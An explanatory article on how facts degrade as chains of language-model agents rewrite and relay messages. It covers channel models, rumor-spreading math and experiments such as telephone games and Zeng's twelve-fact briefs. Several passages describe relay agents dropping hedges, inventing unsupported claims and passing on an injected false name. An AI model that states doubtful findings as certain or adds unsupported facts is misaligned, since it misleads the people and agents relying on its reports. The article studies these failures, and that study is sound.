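# How well information survives many hops through unreliable language model relays

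## Relays, hops and fidelity

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that read and write text, and developers now often set several of them to work on one task. Each one is called an agent and has its own instructions and its own view of the work. Agents share their findings in written messages, and an agent that receives a message usually writes a new one instead of forwarding the old. Each rewrite can drop, change or add information. Decades-old mathematical research on spreading information through unreliable networks bears on how much survives, as do much newer experiments on language models.

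Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a research product along these lines. According to the company's description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his weblog, a lead agent plans the research and creates other agents that search in parallel and condense their findings for the lead agent.

Suppose such a system is looking for a data center site. A research agent finds a filing in which an electric utility estimates that a substation can take about 40 megawatts of new load, pending a study due in March. The research agent writes notes, a summarizing agent turns them into a paragraph, and a planning agent, which sees only the paragraph, reserves land for a 38-megawatt facility. Whether that was sensible depends on how well the two rewritings preserved the utility's estimate and its qualification. The general question is what the last agent can know about the source,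 given the chance of an error at each step, the number of agents that each message goes to, and the number of separate copies that arrive.

A relay is an agent that receives a message and writes a new message meant to carry the same content. A hop is one passage of a message from one agent to the next. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, calls multi-agent LLM systems "at bottom, relay systems", because planners, executors and reviewers all re-encode information at every boundary between them. In the strictest arrangement the first relay sees the original and each later relay sees only its predecessor's message. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write this as

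s<sub>t+1</sub> ~ T(s<sub>t</sub> | C),

which means that the next text is a random draw that depends on the current text s<sub>t</sub> and a fixed instruction C, and on nothing else apart from the model itself. The text is the chain's only memory. Once a fact has dropped out of it, a later relay can restore that fact only by guessing it or by having learned it in training.

In practice, agents often do other work between reading and writing. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) calls it a handoff when one agent writes a brief summary of its findings so far and the next agent continues the work from that summary alone. Unlike plain relaying, a handoff can fail because the first agent never worked out a fact that the next agent needs.

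Fidelity is the share of the source's facts that are still present and correct at a given point or, for a single fact, the probability that it is still present and correct. Measuring it requires a list of facts fixed beforehand. Zeng generates each test message from a list of twelve facts, and warns that scoring a message against another model's output would confuse fidelity with agreement between models. A message with nine of the twelve facts right has a fidelity of 0.75 whether the other three are absent or wrong, although the message with wrong facts is more dangerous to act on. Liu's grading keeps this distinction by marking each fact in a note as right, wrong or absent.

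The score also doesn't penalize additions, so a relay that passes on all twelve facts and makes up five more gets a perfect 1. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) therefore measures additions separately, as the share of statements in a message that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supports.

The remaining terms describe the network around a relay. Fan-out is the number of agents that one agent sends a message to, and fan-in is the number of messages that one agent receives and combines. Anthropic's lead agent has a high fan-out when it assigns the searches and a high fan-in when the findings come back. Redundancy means sending or reading the same content more than once so that the reader can outvote or detect errors. A high fan-in does not by itself provide redundancy. If ten agents report on ten different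 questions, the lead agent gets one copy of each answer.

### Four things that can happen to a fact

A relay can fail to pass a fact on intact in several ways, and each would look different to a planner at the end of the chain.

| Change | What the planner might read about the substation |
|---|---|
| Omission | It has room for new load, pending a study due in March. |
| Substitution by a wrong value | It can take about 400 megawatts, pending a study due in March. |
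| Invention of a new claim | It can take about 40 megawatts, pending a study due in March, and the utility has set this aside for data centers. |
| Loss of a stated uncertainty | It can take 40 megawatts. |

The first three are familiar from research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce unsupported text. *HAD* (2025) classifies them as omission of information, contradiction with the input, and baseless information. Cao and Dou reach similar classes by testing whether the original claim and the new text imply each other. If each implies the other, they are equivalent. The relay has expanded the claim if only the new text implies the original, and contracted it if only the original implies the new text. If the two conflict, the new text contradicts the claim, and if none of these relations holds, the text has drifted from the claim or lost it.

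The fourth change, deleting a hedge, fits awkwardly into such a scheme. "The substation can take 40 megawatts" implies "The substation may be able to take 40 megawatts", but not the reverse. Under the two-way test, a relay that deletes the hedge has therefore expanded the claim, even though it only removed words.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, explain how this happens at a handoff. An agent that was nearly undecided between two readings can write exactly the same output as an agent that was sure of one. The next agent receives the decision without the doubt behind it, and may trust it more than it should because the message looks clean. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system with this weakness in its design. One agent interviews a sender, a second extracts the content into a stored record, and a third answers the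 recipient's questions from that record, whose format does not adequately separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims. Ghafouri and Ferrara therefore track hedges, quotations and attributions as separate items, alongside names, dates and amounts.

### The binary symmetric channel

Most of the relevant mathematics starts with the binary symmetric channel, which transmits a single bit rather than a paragraph of prose. Whether the input is 0 or 1, the channel outputs the same bit with probability 1 − δ and the opposite bit with probability δ. The flip rate δ is 0 for a perfect channel. At δ = 1/2, the output is a coin toss that carries no information about the input. Larger values need no separate treatment, because a receiver who knew that most bits arrived reversed could flip every bit.

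Feinerman, Haeupler and Korman (2013), in *Breathe before Speaking*, model a population of agents that communicate over this channel. Each message is a single bit, which noise flips independently with probability at most 1/2 − ε, so it arrives correctly with probability at least 1/2 + ε. The researchers had insects and cells in mind more than computers, since engineers can make line noise negligible by adding enough error-correcting bits. The lines between AI agents also deliver text letter for letter, so the noise in a language model relay comes from the rewriting. One use of the channel therefore represents a relay reading and rewriting a message once, and better cables would not lower δ.

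Of the four changes, the bit-flip model captures only substitution, and strictly only for facts with two possible values. "Has the utility finished its study?" has two possible answers, so a relay that changes the no to a yes has flipped a bit. The 40-megawatt figure has any number of wrong values. The model overstates how often a second error would correct such a figure, because a second flip always restores a bit, but a second mistake will seldom change 400 back to 40.

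The binary symmetric channel doesn't model omission, because its receiver always gets a bit. Two other channels come closer. In an erasure channel the receiver can see that a bit is missing, while in a deletion channel the bit is dropped with no sign that it is missing. For a planner, a form with an empty capacity field is like an erasure, and a smooth paragraph that doesn't mention capacity is like a deletion.

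Hidden errors can reduce a channel's capacity much more than equally frequent visible gaps. Capacity is the most information per use that any coding scheme can send through a channel while keeping errors as rare as one likes. A channel that erases one bit in ten, leaving visible gaps, has a capacity of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 bits per use. If the channel instead flips one bit in ten, so that the errors are hidden, its capacity is 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits per use, where H(δ) = −δ log<sub>2</sub> δ − (1 − δ) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − δ).

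The bit-flip model cannot represent a detail that a relay invents, because no bit was sent for it. It can represent a stated uncertainty as a separate yes-or-no fact, such as "does the source call this figure provisional?", and a relay that loses the hedge then flips a yes to a no. But if relays are more likely to drop a hedge than to add one, the channel is not symmetric, and a single flip rate does not describe it.

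### Noise, corruption, truth and agreement

A flip rate describes noise, meaning random errors that occur regardless of how much harm they would do. Corruption is deliberate error. A corrupted relay may send anything, including different false messages to different recipients. An attacker who controls one can alter only the fact that matters and leave the harmless ones alone, so the relay could still have excellent average fidelity. Feinerman and colleagues note that research on fault tolerance in computing had concentrated on crashed machines and undelivered messages at one extreme and adversaries at the other, and had somewhat neglected random distortion.

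*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic statement of the adversarial case. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent. The first condition is agreement, and the second is fidelity, with the commander as the source. Fidelity guarantees agreement when the commander is loyal. The lieutenants can still agree perfectly when the commander is a traitor, but their agreement is then no evidence that the order was a good one.

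Fidelity is separate from truth. If the utility typed 40 megawatts by mistake and the substation can take only 14, a chain that delivers the figure of 40 has perfect fidelity but leaves the planner with a false belief. A relay that changed the figure to 14 would lower fidelity but raise accuracy. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* for a claim c and a reference text R. R may support c, contradict it, or do neither. Whether c is true is a separate question, which matters most when R does neither. For example, if a summarizer adds the correct name of a county that the source doesn't mention, the addition is unsupported by the source but true.

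*HalluLens* (2025) makes a similar distinction, based on whether an evaluator checks a text against the material the model received, in its input or in training, or against established knowledge about the world. Cao and Dou caution that a relay does not make an unsupported claim in the source supported by preserving it, and is not necessarily wrong to contradict it. Results about flip rates and hops concern fidelity, and they apply to truth only as far as the source is trustworthy.

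### How far a message travels when nothing goes wrong

The number of hops between a source and a typical reader depends on how the message spreads. The push protocol, a model without noise, gives the baseline. One of n agents starts with a rumor, and in each round, every agent that has the rumor sends it to one other agent chosen at random. Computer scientists became interested in such schemes as a way to keep many copies of a database consistent.

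The rumor spreads in two main phases. At first nearly every call reaches someone new, so the number of informed agents doubles each round. Later most calls go to agents that already know. If a fraction x of the agents is still uninformed, the other (1 − x)n agents each make one random call. Any given uninformed agent receives none of these calls with probability close to e<sup>−(1−x)</sup>, so the uninformed fraction after the round is about x·e<sup>x−1</sup>. When x is close to 1, this formula reproduces the doubling. When x is close to 0, it divides the number of uninformed agents by e, about 2.72, each round. The doubling phase takes about log<sub>2</sub> n rounds, and reaching the remaining agents takes about ln n more.

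Frieze and Grimmett proved in 1985 that the total number of rounds is close to log<sub>2</sub> n + ln n. Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020) showed in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* that the expected number exceeds that sum by about 1.18. A thousand agents need about 18 rounds and a million need about 35.

A planned schedule can spread a rumor in fewer rounds than random push. *Simple and Optimal Randomized Fault-Tolerant Rumor Spreading* (Doerr, Doerr and colleagues, 2018) describes one for agents numbered in binary from 0. In round i, each informed agent calls the agent whose number differs from its own only in the i-th digit. With 1,024 agents, the schedule finishes in 10 rounds and uses 1,023 messages, and no scheme in which each agent makes one call per round can do better. Random push needs on the order of n log n messages, but it is more robust, because a single crashed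 agent in the planned schedule cuts off everyone who would have heard the rumor through it.

A message can reach an agent in fewer hops than rounds, because an agent that learns the rumor early keeps telling others in later rounds. In the planned schedule, the number of hops from agent 0 to any other agent equals the number of ones in that agent's number in binary, which for 1,024 agents is at most ten and on average five. Path lengths in random push also grow with the logarithm of n. Feinerman and colleagues put the number of intermediate agents between the source and a typical agent at roughly log n if everyone forwards the message immediately.

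Path length grows logarithmically with the number of agents, so without noise, reaching a large audience is barely harder than reaching a small one. In the planned schedule, going from about a thousand agents to about a million adds only five hops to the average path. With noise, each hop is another rewriting that can flip a fact, so messages become less reliable with distance unless agents wait and compare several messages before sending their own, as they do in noisy gossip protocols.

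## How error builds up along a single chain

In a single chain, each relay sees only the previous relay's message, so it has no other copy to compare. If every hop has a small chance of damaging a fact, the chance that the fact arrives intact falls with each hop. How far it falls depends on how many values the fact could take.

### Yes-or-no facts

Suppose the source states that the utility has not finished its study, and each relay reverses this statement with probability δ, regardless of what earlier relays did. Let p<sub>k</sub> be the probability that the message is right after k hops. It can be right after one more hop in two ways. Either it was right and the relay left it alone, which has probability (1 − δ)p<sub>k</sub>, or it was wrong and the relay reversed it back, which has probability δ(1 − p<sub>k</sub>). Together these give

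p<sub>k+1</sub> = (1 − δ)p<sub>k</sub> + δ(1 − p<sub>k</sub>) = δ + (1 − 2δ)p<sub>k</sub>.

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

p<sub>k+1</sub> − 1/2 = (1 − 2δ)(p<sub>k</sub> − 1/2).

The message's advantage over a coin toss therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2δ at every hop. The advantage starts at 1/2, because the source's own statement is right with probability 1, so

p<sub>k</sub> = (1 + (1 − 2δ)<sup>k</sup>)/2.

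With δ = 0.05 and k = 20, (1 − 2δ)<sup>k</sup> is 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12, so p<sub>k</sub> is about 0.56. A planner at the end of the chain would be right about the study 56% of the time, barely better than a coin flip, even though each relay is 95% reliable.

Treating the errors as coin tosses gives the same number. A relay that reverses a bit 5% of the time is equivalent to one that replaces the bit with a coin toss 10% of the time, since half of the tosses restore the old value. The chance that none of the 20 relays tosses a coin is 12%, and in those cases the planner reads the original bit. In the other 88% of cases it reads a coin toss, which is right half the time. The planner is therefore right 12% + 44% = 56% of the time.

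### Facts with many possible values

A lucky guess is much less likely to recover the substation's 40 megawatts. Suppose each relay replaces the right figure with a wrong one with probability e, and later mistakes almost never change it back. The figure then survives k hops only if every relay copies it correctly, which has probability (1 − e)<sup>k</sup>. For e = 0.05 and k = 20, that is about 36%. The same formula applies when relays omit the figure instead of changing it.

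| Hops | Yes-or-no fact still right | Many-valued fact still right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 77% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 56% | 36% |
| 50 | 50% | 8% |

The relays in the two columns are equally reliable, so in both cases 36% of messages pass through 20 hops without an error. For the yes-or-no fact, a further 20% are reversed an even number of times and end up correct by accident. If each error picks one of the wrong values at random, a fact with ten equally likely values is correct 39% of the time after 20 hops, and one with a hundred values is correct 36% of the time.

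On short chains the difference hardly matters, because both formulas are close to 1 − ke when ke is small. Long chains need very reliable relays, since a figure has a 95% chance of surviving 20 hops only if each relay damages it no more than about once in 400 rewritings.

### What a later relay cannot restore

Information theorists measure what a message reveals about its source by mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty from reading the message. Write S for the source and X<sub>k</sub> for the message after k hops. If each relay sees only its predecessor's message, then

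I(S; X<sub>k+1</sub>) ≤ I(S; X<sub>k</sub>).

By the data processing inequality, no relay can add information about the source that the message it received did not carry. A reader of the earlier message could imitate the next relay, so that relay's output cannot support a better guess about the source. If both answers about the study were equally likely beforehand, the message carries about 0.71 bits after one hop at δ = 0.05 and about 0.01 bits after 20. Even a very capable twenty-first relay could not recover the other 0.99 bits from the text, though it could make the text clearer.

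To recover lost information, a relay would need another route to the source, such as rereading the filing. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides a planner's risk of error into the lowest risk its current information allows and the excess that comes from using that information badly. More review can reduce only the excess, while a new look at the source can lower the minimum. In the paper's example, a service center has regular capacity for eleven of twelve appointments. A reviewer can tell from existing reports that a schedule exceeds capacity, but if those reports name no outside provider, someone has to open another record before the center can assign the twelfth appointment.

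### One agent or several

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used the inequality to argue against dividing work among agents. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent could read, and M the messages several agents write from C. Then M carries no more information about Y than C does. An agent with C could also write M itself and apply whatever rule the receiving agent would use, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the receiving agent's.

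Tran and Kiela compared the arrangements on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, using four models and equal budgets of "thinking tokens", the words and word fragments that a model generates while reasoning. The arrangement most like a relay chain was a sequential pipeline, in which a planner divides the question into steps, workers solve them in order and pass messages forward, and a last agent combines the results. With 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent averaged about 42% correct and the pipeline 38% to 39%. At 100 tokens, the pipeline scored 36% and the single agent 29%, but Tran and Kiela gave this result little weight because they considered the budget too small for useful reasoning.

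Other multi-agent designs lost less. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed 96 comparisons from the study and found that the multi-agent systems trailed by 0.7 percentage points on average. Without the sequential pipeline they led by 0.2 points, so the deficit came from the design that most resembles a chain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also notes that this kind of argument compares ideal readers, whereas a real model often does better when it uses more computation on the same information. The inequality alone therefore cannot rank two systems with equal token budgets.

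The main reply concerns the premise that one agent can use its whole context without loss. Tran and Kiela state this premise and tested what happens when it fails, by corrupting the text given to one of the models. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led, but at 70% the pipeline was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what a long working history looks like, narrowed the single agent's lead but did not reverse it.

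Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, let an agent's failure rate depend on how much text it has accumulated. If the rate stays flat, handoffs only add errors, so a single agent always does at least as well as a series of agents. If the rate rises enough, a series of fresh agents does better on long tasks, because starting each one with a short context avoids more errors than the handoffs introduce. They tested this by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, keep the running balance of a ledger, with each transaction adding about 400 tokens. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when it had read under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it had read over 36,000.

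In the alternative system, a new agent took over every five transactions and started from a short note. This system got the final balance right on 64% of ledgers with 20 transactions, compared with 49% for the single agent. With 100 transactions, it got 10% right and the single agent got none. The model had predicted that the fresh agents would become more accurate than the single agent at about 10 transactions. The shortest ledgers had 20, so the experiment confirmed that fresh agents did better on long tasks but didn't test where their advantage began.

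How much a short message helps also depends on which model reads it. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 comparisons on five benchmarks with three models. Condensed messages helped most when they kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially if the model was weak. When they lost needed details, the gains shrank or reversed, particularly for stronger models, which could already find what mattered in the full text. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly describes how an agent that receives the full context has to use part of its limited budget to work out what is relevant.

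These results are compatible with the inequality. A one-paragraph summary contains no more information than the forty-page filing it summarizes, but a planner may be more likely to notice the capacity figure in the summary, provided the summary includes it.

### Total distortion over many steps

*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about long chains. It studies one agent that makes a series of calls to outside tools, such as a database, and may base each query on earlier answers. Each response gets a distortion score from 0 to 1, which combines a measure of difference in meaning with the mismatch between the facts in the response and those it should have contained. D(T) is the sum of these scores over T steps.

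The analysis requires the influence of each response on later ones to fade. If two runs are identical up to some step and then differ, their next scores may differ by as much as 1, but k steps after the split, for k of 2 or more, their scores may differ by at most α(βB)<sup>k−2</sup>. Here α, at most 1, measures the sensitivity of later responses, β is the rate at which influence decays per step, and B is the largest number of later queries that one response directly affects. βB must be below 1.

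The proof follows a running forecast of the final total. The forecast is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. Because influence fades geometrically, a single new response can move the forecast by at most c = 1 + α/(1 − βB). A standard result for martingales with bounded steps, Azuma's inequality, then implies that with probability at least 1 − η,

D(T) < E[D(T)] + c√(2T ln(1/η)),

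where E[D(T)] is the expected total. The total therefore grows at most linearly, with deviations of order √T above its expected value. The linear part follows from the scoring alone, since T scores of at most 1 cannot add up to more than T. In their conference abstract, Fan and colleagues accordingly describe the limit on deviations as the substantive guarantee.

This guarantee is very loose for short chains. With α = 1, β = 0.7 and B = 1, c is about 4.3. Over ten steps at 95% confidence, the permitted deviation is about 33, although the total cannot exceed 10. The permitted deviation stays larger than T until the chain has more than 110 steps.

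The experiments used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and chains of 10 to 60 steps. Distortion accumulated at a steady rate of about 0.5 per step, which is evidence against runaway error. The scoring also penalized paraphrases, so a rate of 0.5 does not mean that half the facts were wrong. When Fan and colleagues scored only similarity of meaning, distortion fell by about 80%.

The experiments tested the theorem itself less severely. The upper limits in the published graphs use a constant calculated for one particular pattern of decay, which is much smaller than the theorem's. Even with this smaller constant, the limit for one model at ten steps was 9.15 out of a possible 10, while the measured average was 5.26. The program also generated each new query from earlier ones with a preset probability β, which built in much of the fading influence that the theorem assumes. The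 tools returned fixed, stored answers, and no second agent took part.

### Linear totals and exponential survival

The expected number of errors can grow linearly with the number of hops while the probability that a single fact survives falls exponentially. Suppose each of 20 relays damages the substation figure with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The expected number of damaging hops is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and it would be 2 after 40 hops. The probability of no damaging hop is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, and it falls to 13% after 40 hops. For k hops with a small error probability e at each hop, the probability of survival is close to exp(−ke), where ke is the expected number of errors, so survival falls exponentially because ke grows linearly with k.

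The two approaches also score different things. Fan and colleagues compare each response with the facts that response should contain, so an agent can make a mistake at step 3 and still get a perfect score at step 4. Fidelity compares every message with the original source. If the third relay deletes the 40-megawatt figure, the figure will normally still be missing at the twentieth, so the effect of the deletion has not faded. A pure relay chain therefore violates the assumption behind the √T bound, unless some relay can consult the source again.

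### How well the assumptions fit language models

Both survival formulas assume the same error rate at every hop. In the ledger experiment, this assumption failed badly for agents with a growing history, but it is closer to true for relays that pass on short messages. The agents that started afresh every five transactions failed about 3.3% of the time on most kinds of transaction, because their contexts stayed short. If messages grow along the chain, the error rate will probably rise too. Survival is also lower, for the same average loss, when some hops lose more than others. If one relay in a chain of 20 loses half the facts and the others lose 2.6% each, the average loss is still 5%, but survival falls from 36% to 30%.

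Differences between facts have a larger effect, in the opposite direction. Suppose nine tenths of the facts in a message are never damaged, and each of the rest has a 50% chance of being damaged at each hop. The first hop loses 5% on average, as before, but about 90% of the facts survive 20 hops because nearly all the losses come early. The loss at a single hop is then a poor guide to the loss over a long chain. Average fidelity may also be high even when the chain has lost the one fragile detail that the planner needed, perhaps the pending study.

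In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to the claim that long model outputs must fail because each token carries the same small risk of error, e. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they assign these critical tokens a higher error rate than the rest. If their number grows slowly with length, or stops growing, reliability falls much more slowly than (1 − e)<sup>n</sup> for n tokens. They call the argument a synthesis of other studies and have not fitted it to data. The argument also applies only partly to relays. A long text may need few critical decisions, but every relay in a chain must reproduce the same critical figure, which puts it at risk again at each hop.

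Errors at different hops are not independent either. Some messages are harder to relay than others, so failures cluster on the hard ones and more of the easy ones survive than the formula predicts. On ledgers with 50 transactions, Anchan and Sen predicted that the single agent would get everything right 1% of the time if its steps were independent, but it did so 6% of the time. An early error can also cause later ones. Some of the ledger transactions charged a percentage fee on the current balance. Late in the ledgers, the fresh agents charged the wrong amount in 283 of 340 cases when the balance they started from was already wrong, and in 3 of 55 when it was right. A relay that only restates facts has fewer chances to compound an error this way than one that calculates. But if one relay changes 40 megawatts to 400 and the next uses that figure to work out how large a facility the site can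 support, the chain contains two false figures.

The last assumption is that relays do not correct mistakes from their own knowledge. Suppose a relay damages a right fact with probability e and repairs a wrong one with probability r. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyzes this process for agents that revise their answers in rounds of debate, and the same algebra applies to hops. If e + r is below 1, the probability of being right moves steadily toward

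r/(r + e),

and the remaining distance shrinks by the factor 1 − e − r at each hop. Setting r equal to e gives the yes-or-no formula with its limit of 1/2. Setting r to zero gives (1 − e)<sup>k</sup>. With e = 0.05 and r = 0.2, fidelity levels off at 80% however long the chain becomes.

Even a modest ability to repair facts would therefore matter more than the number of hops. A relay may be able to repair well-known facts, such as the capital of a country, because it also learned them in training. It has not learned a utility's estimate in an obscure filing, so r is close to zero and (1 − e)<sup>k</sup> is the better approximation. A relay that uses general knowledge to "correct" an unusual capacity to a typical one will repair some errors, but it will also introduce an error for any substation whose capacity really is unusual.

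## What chains of language models lose in experiments

The survival formulas depend on e, the probability that a relay damages a fact, and only experiments can supply its value. Published results vary widely. In one experiment, six relays in a row delivered every fact in their messages. In another, a chain of five agents answered multiple-choice questions less accurately than random guessing. The models' ability explains some of this gap, but the task explains more, because the first chain only had to copy a message while the second had to turn it into something else.

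### Early telephone games

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) takes its design from research on how culture changes as people pass it on. The researchers gave a model a text written by a person, with an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They gave the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but did not check facts.

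To find out how much a chain's end depended on its beginning, they fitted a straight line for each property:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, feeding the output into further chains of the same length moves the property toward I/(1 − s), called an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, so at a strength of 1 the line predicts the same final value for every starting text. The algebra is the same for a relay that repairs some errors and introduces others, where fidelity settles at r/(r + e).

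Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. The changes relays make therefore have a direction, unlike the bit flips of a binary symmetric channel. They can also be too small to notice in a single step. For example, reading difficulty was about the same after one rewrite but changed dramatically over a whole chain.

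Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, did check facts. They had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English passages of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because of a large rock. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 survived all 200 translations, but the final text had the wrong currency and the wrong vehicle, and described money being received instead of a fine being paid.

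The researchers had another model judge what share of each version's statements the original supported. Unlike fidelity, this score does not penalize omitted facts. Facts disappeared about five times as fast through Thai as through French. When each round trip passed through both languages and the chain switched at random between two models, the original supported only 6% of the statements after ten rounds, or 30 translations. A constant loss of about 9% per translation would produce that result, but it would leave practically nothing after 100 rounds, when the score was still 4%, so a constant rate describes the early part of these chains much better than the late part.

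Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, reduced the damage, as did using a more restrictive prompt. With the temperature near zero, the score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, presumably because the model had reached a text that stayed the same when it was translated and then translated back.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of research that simulates societies with language models, tests the instruction more directly. The researchers repeated an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, each told to convey the message "as accurately as possible". When they removed those words, the message's similarity in meaning to the original fell significantly faster. When they instead asked for a message that was as inaccurate as possible, the result did not differ significantly from the version without an accuracy instruction. This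 second comparison was much less precise than the first, so it is weak evidence that an uninstructed relay does as badly as one told to be inaccurate. The first comparison shows that an error rate depends on the instructions as well as the model. A rate measured with an accuracy instruction may be too low for an agent whose prompt doesn't mention accuracy.

### Twelve facts over six hops

Zeng ran the most tightly controlled test of copying. A program generated short project briefs, each built from twelve invented facts, such as who owns a ticket, how many days remain before a deadline, which system has to move first, and what the team must not do. Because the facts were invented, no relay could have learned them in training. The first relay read the brief, and each of the next five read only the previous relay's message. Every relay was told to restate the complete handoff in a fixed format.

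The five formats were free prose, prose with a precision instruction, JSON, triples and key-value lines. The precision instruction told the relay to convey every fact and to keep numbers, names and codes verbatim. JSON stores values under named keys, here always the same six: title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions. Triples are lines with a subject, a predicate and an object. In the key-value lines, the relay could choose its own key for each fact.

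To score each message, a strong model read only that message in a separate call and answered twelve questions about it, and a program compared the answers with the original list. A second score, computed without a model, counted the facts that appeared in their exact original wording. The strong relay was DeepSeek-v4-flash. The weak one was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Both relays handled the 50 briefs used for this table.

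| Format | Strong relay: facts right after six hops | Weak relay: percentage points lost between the first and sixth hop |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with precision instruction | 100% | 14.5 |
| Free prose | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| Fixed-key JSON | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Triples | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Key-value lines | 97.7% | 14.2 |

On a larger set of 100 briefs, the strong relay kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. Most losses happened at the first hop. Converting a brief into key-value lines lowered the share of facts kept by 2.7 points, and the messages didn't change after that. Free prose was the exception: it declined slowly, losing 0.4 points by the sixth hop. A second strong model showed the same pattern in an incomplete run scored by exact wording. Prose with the precision instruction was shorter than JSON, at 143 tokens per message versus 194.

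Real agents rarely only copy messages, so Zeng also asked the strong relay to identify the most urgent part of the handoff at each hop, and explain why, before passing it on. Messages became 24% to 53% longer, but fidelity changed by less than 2 points in every format. This test is milder than real work because a program removed the analysis before the next relay saw the message. Nobody repeated it with the weak relay, which had much more room to get worse.

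### Losses at the first hop and later

The weak relay ended with 61% to 82% of the facts, depending on the format. It almost always produced valid JSON, so the losses were in content. In three formats, its messages scored 3 to 5 points better on exact wording than on the questions. Zeng takes this as a sign that the words survived but the relations between them became muddled, as happened to the $50,000 in the story about the lorry.

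A format can affect fidelity both when a relay first converts the brief and when later relays copy the result. Rewriting prose as prose is easy, and with the precision instruction, 96% of facts were right after the first hop. Sorting the same facts into a rigid scheme is harder for a small model, and only 80% survived conversion to JSON and 77% to key-value lines.

After the first hop, JSON preserved facts best. Of the facts that were correct after that hop, 94% were still correct after the sixth, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats. This moved JSON from fourth place to second. The precision instruction still led at the sixth hop, with 82% of facts correct to JSON's 75%. If both formats kept losing facts at their earlier rates, JSON would overtake it around the ninth or tenth hop, but no chain in the experiment ran that long.

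JSON and key-value lines are both rigid formats, and both lost similar amounts at the first hop. After that, the key-value messages lost three times as much as the JSON messages, so rigidity alone can't explain JSON's advantage. Zeng suggests that JSON's fixed keys gave every fact a stable place, which each relay could find and fill again. In key-value lines, a relay can rename or merge keys. But the experiment included only one format with fixed keys, so the benefit could also come from JSON's nested structure or from the large amount of JSON in the model's training data.

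Given these two effects, Zeng advises choosing the format to suit the weakest relay in a chain. Precise prose suits short chains and strong relays, and fixed-key JSON suits long chains of weak ones. A strong model could also do the first conversion and leave the copying to cheaper models. Based on the results, this should avoid most of both losses, but the experiment did not test it.

### A wrong name in the chain

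A format that preserves correct facts might preserve false ones equally well. To test this, Zeng passed 40 briefs in each format through three hops of the weak relay. A program then replaced one person's name with a plausible name from outside the brief, and each chain continued twice, once with the true name and once with the false one. The replacement was possible in 164 of the 200 chains. In the others, the relays had already lost the name.

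After three more hops, the false name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, while the true name remained in 86% to 100% of the unaltered continuations. The relays therefore kept both names about equally often. Key-value lines were the most likely to lose the false name, but they were also the worst format for keeping facts in general. The value of r in the repair formula was close to zero, which is unsurprising because nothing else in the message identified the real owner.

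The false name caused no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. The experiment could rule out average losses above 3 points for triples and above 13 points for free prose, so smaller losses may have gone unnoticed. The false fact was also an owner's name, which few other facts depend on. A wrong capacity for the substation is more dangerous than a wrong contact person at the utility, because a planner uses the capacity to calculate other things.

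### Stages that transform the content

Ao and colleagues reported a much steeper fall in the first version of their paper (March 2026). They used 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A single agent running GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of them correctly. Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents in a row, 43.5% with three, and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

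Each agent in the three-agent chain did part of the work of answering a question, rather than copying a message. The first agent saw the question but was told not to answer it. It wrote two or three paragraphs explaining the question and identifying the relevant fields of knowledge. The second agent reasoned through the options using only that analysis, and the third chose a letter using only the second agent's message. The first agent was not told to repeat the options, so a later agent might have had to pick a letter without knowing what the letters stood for.

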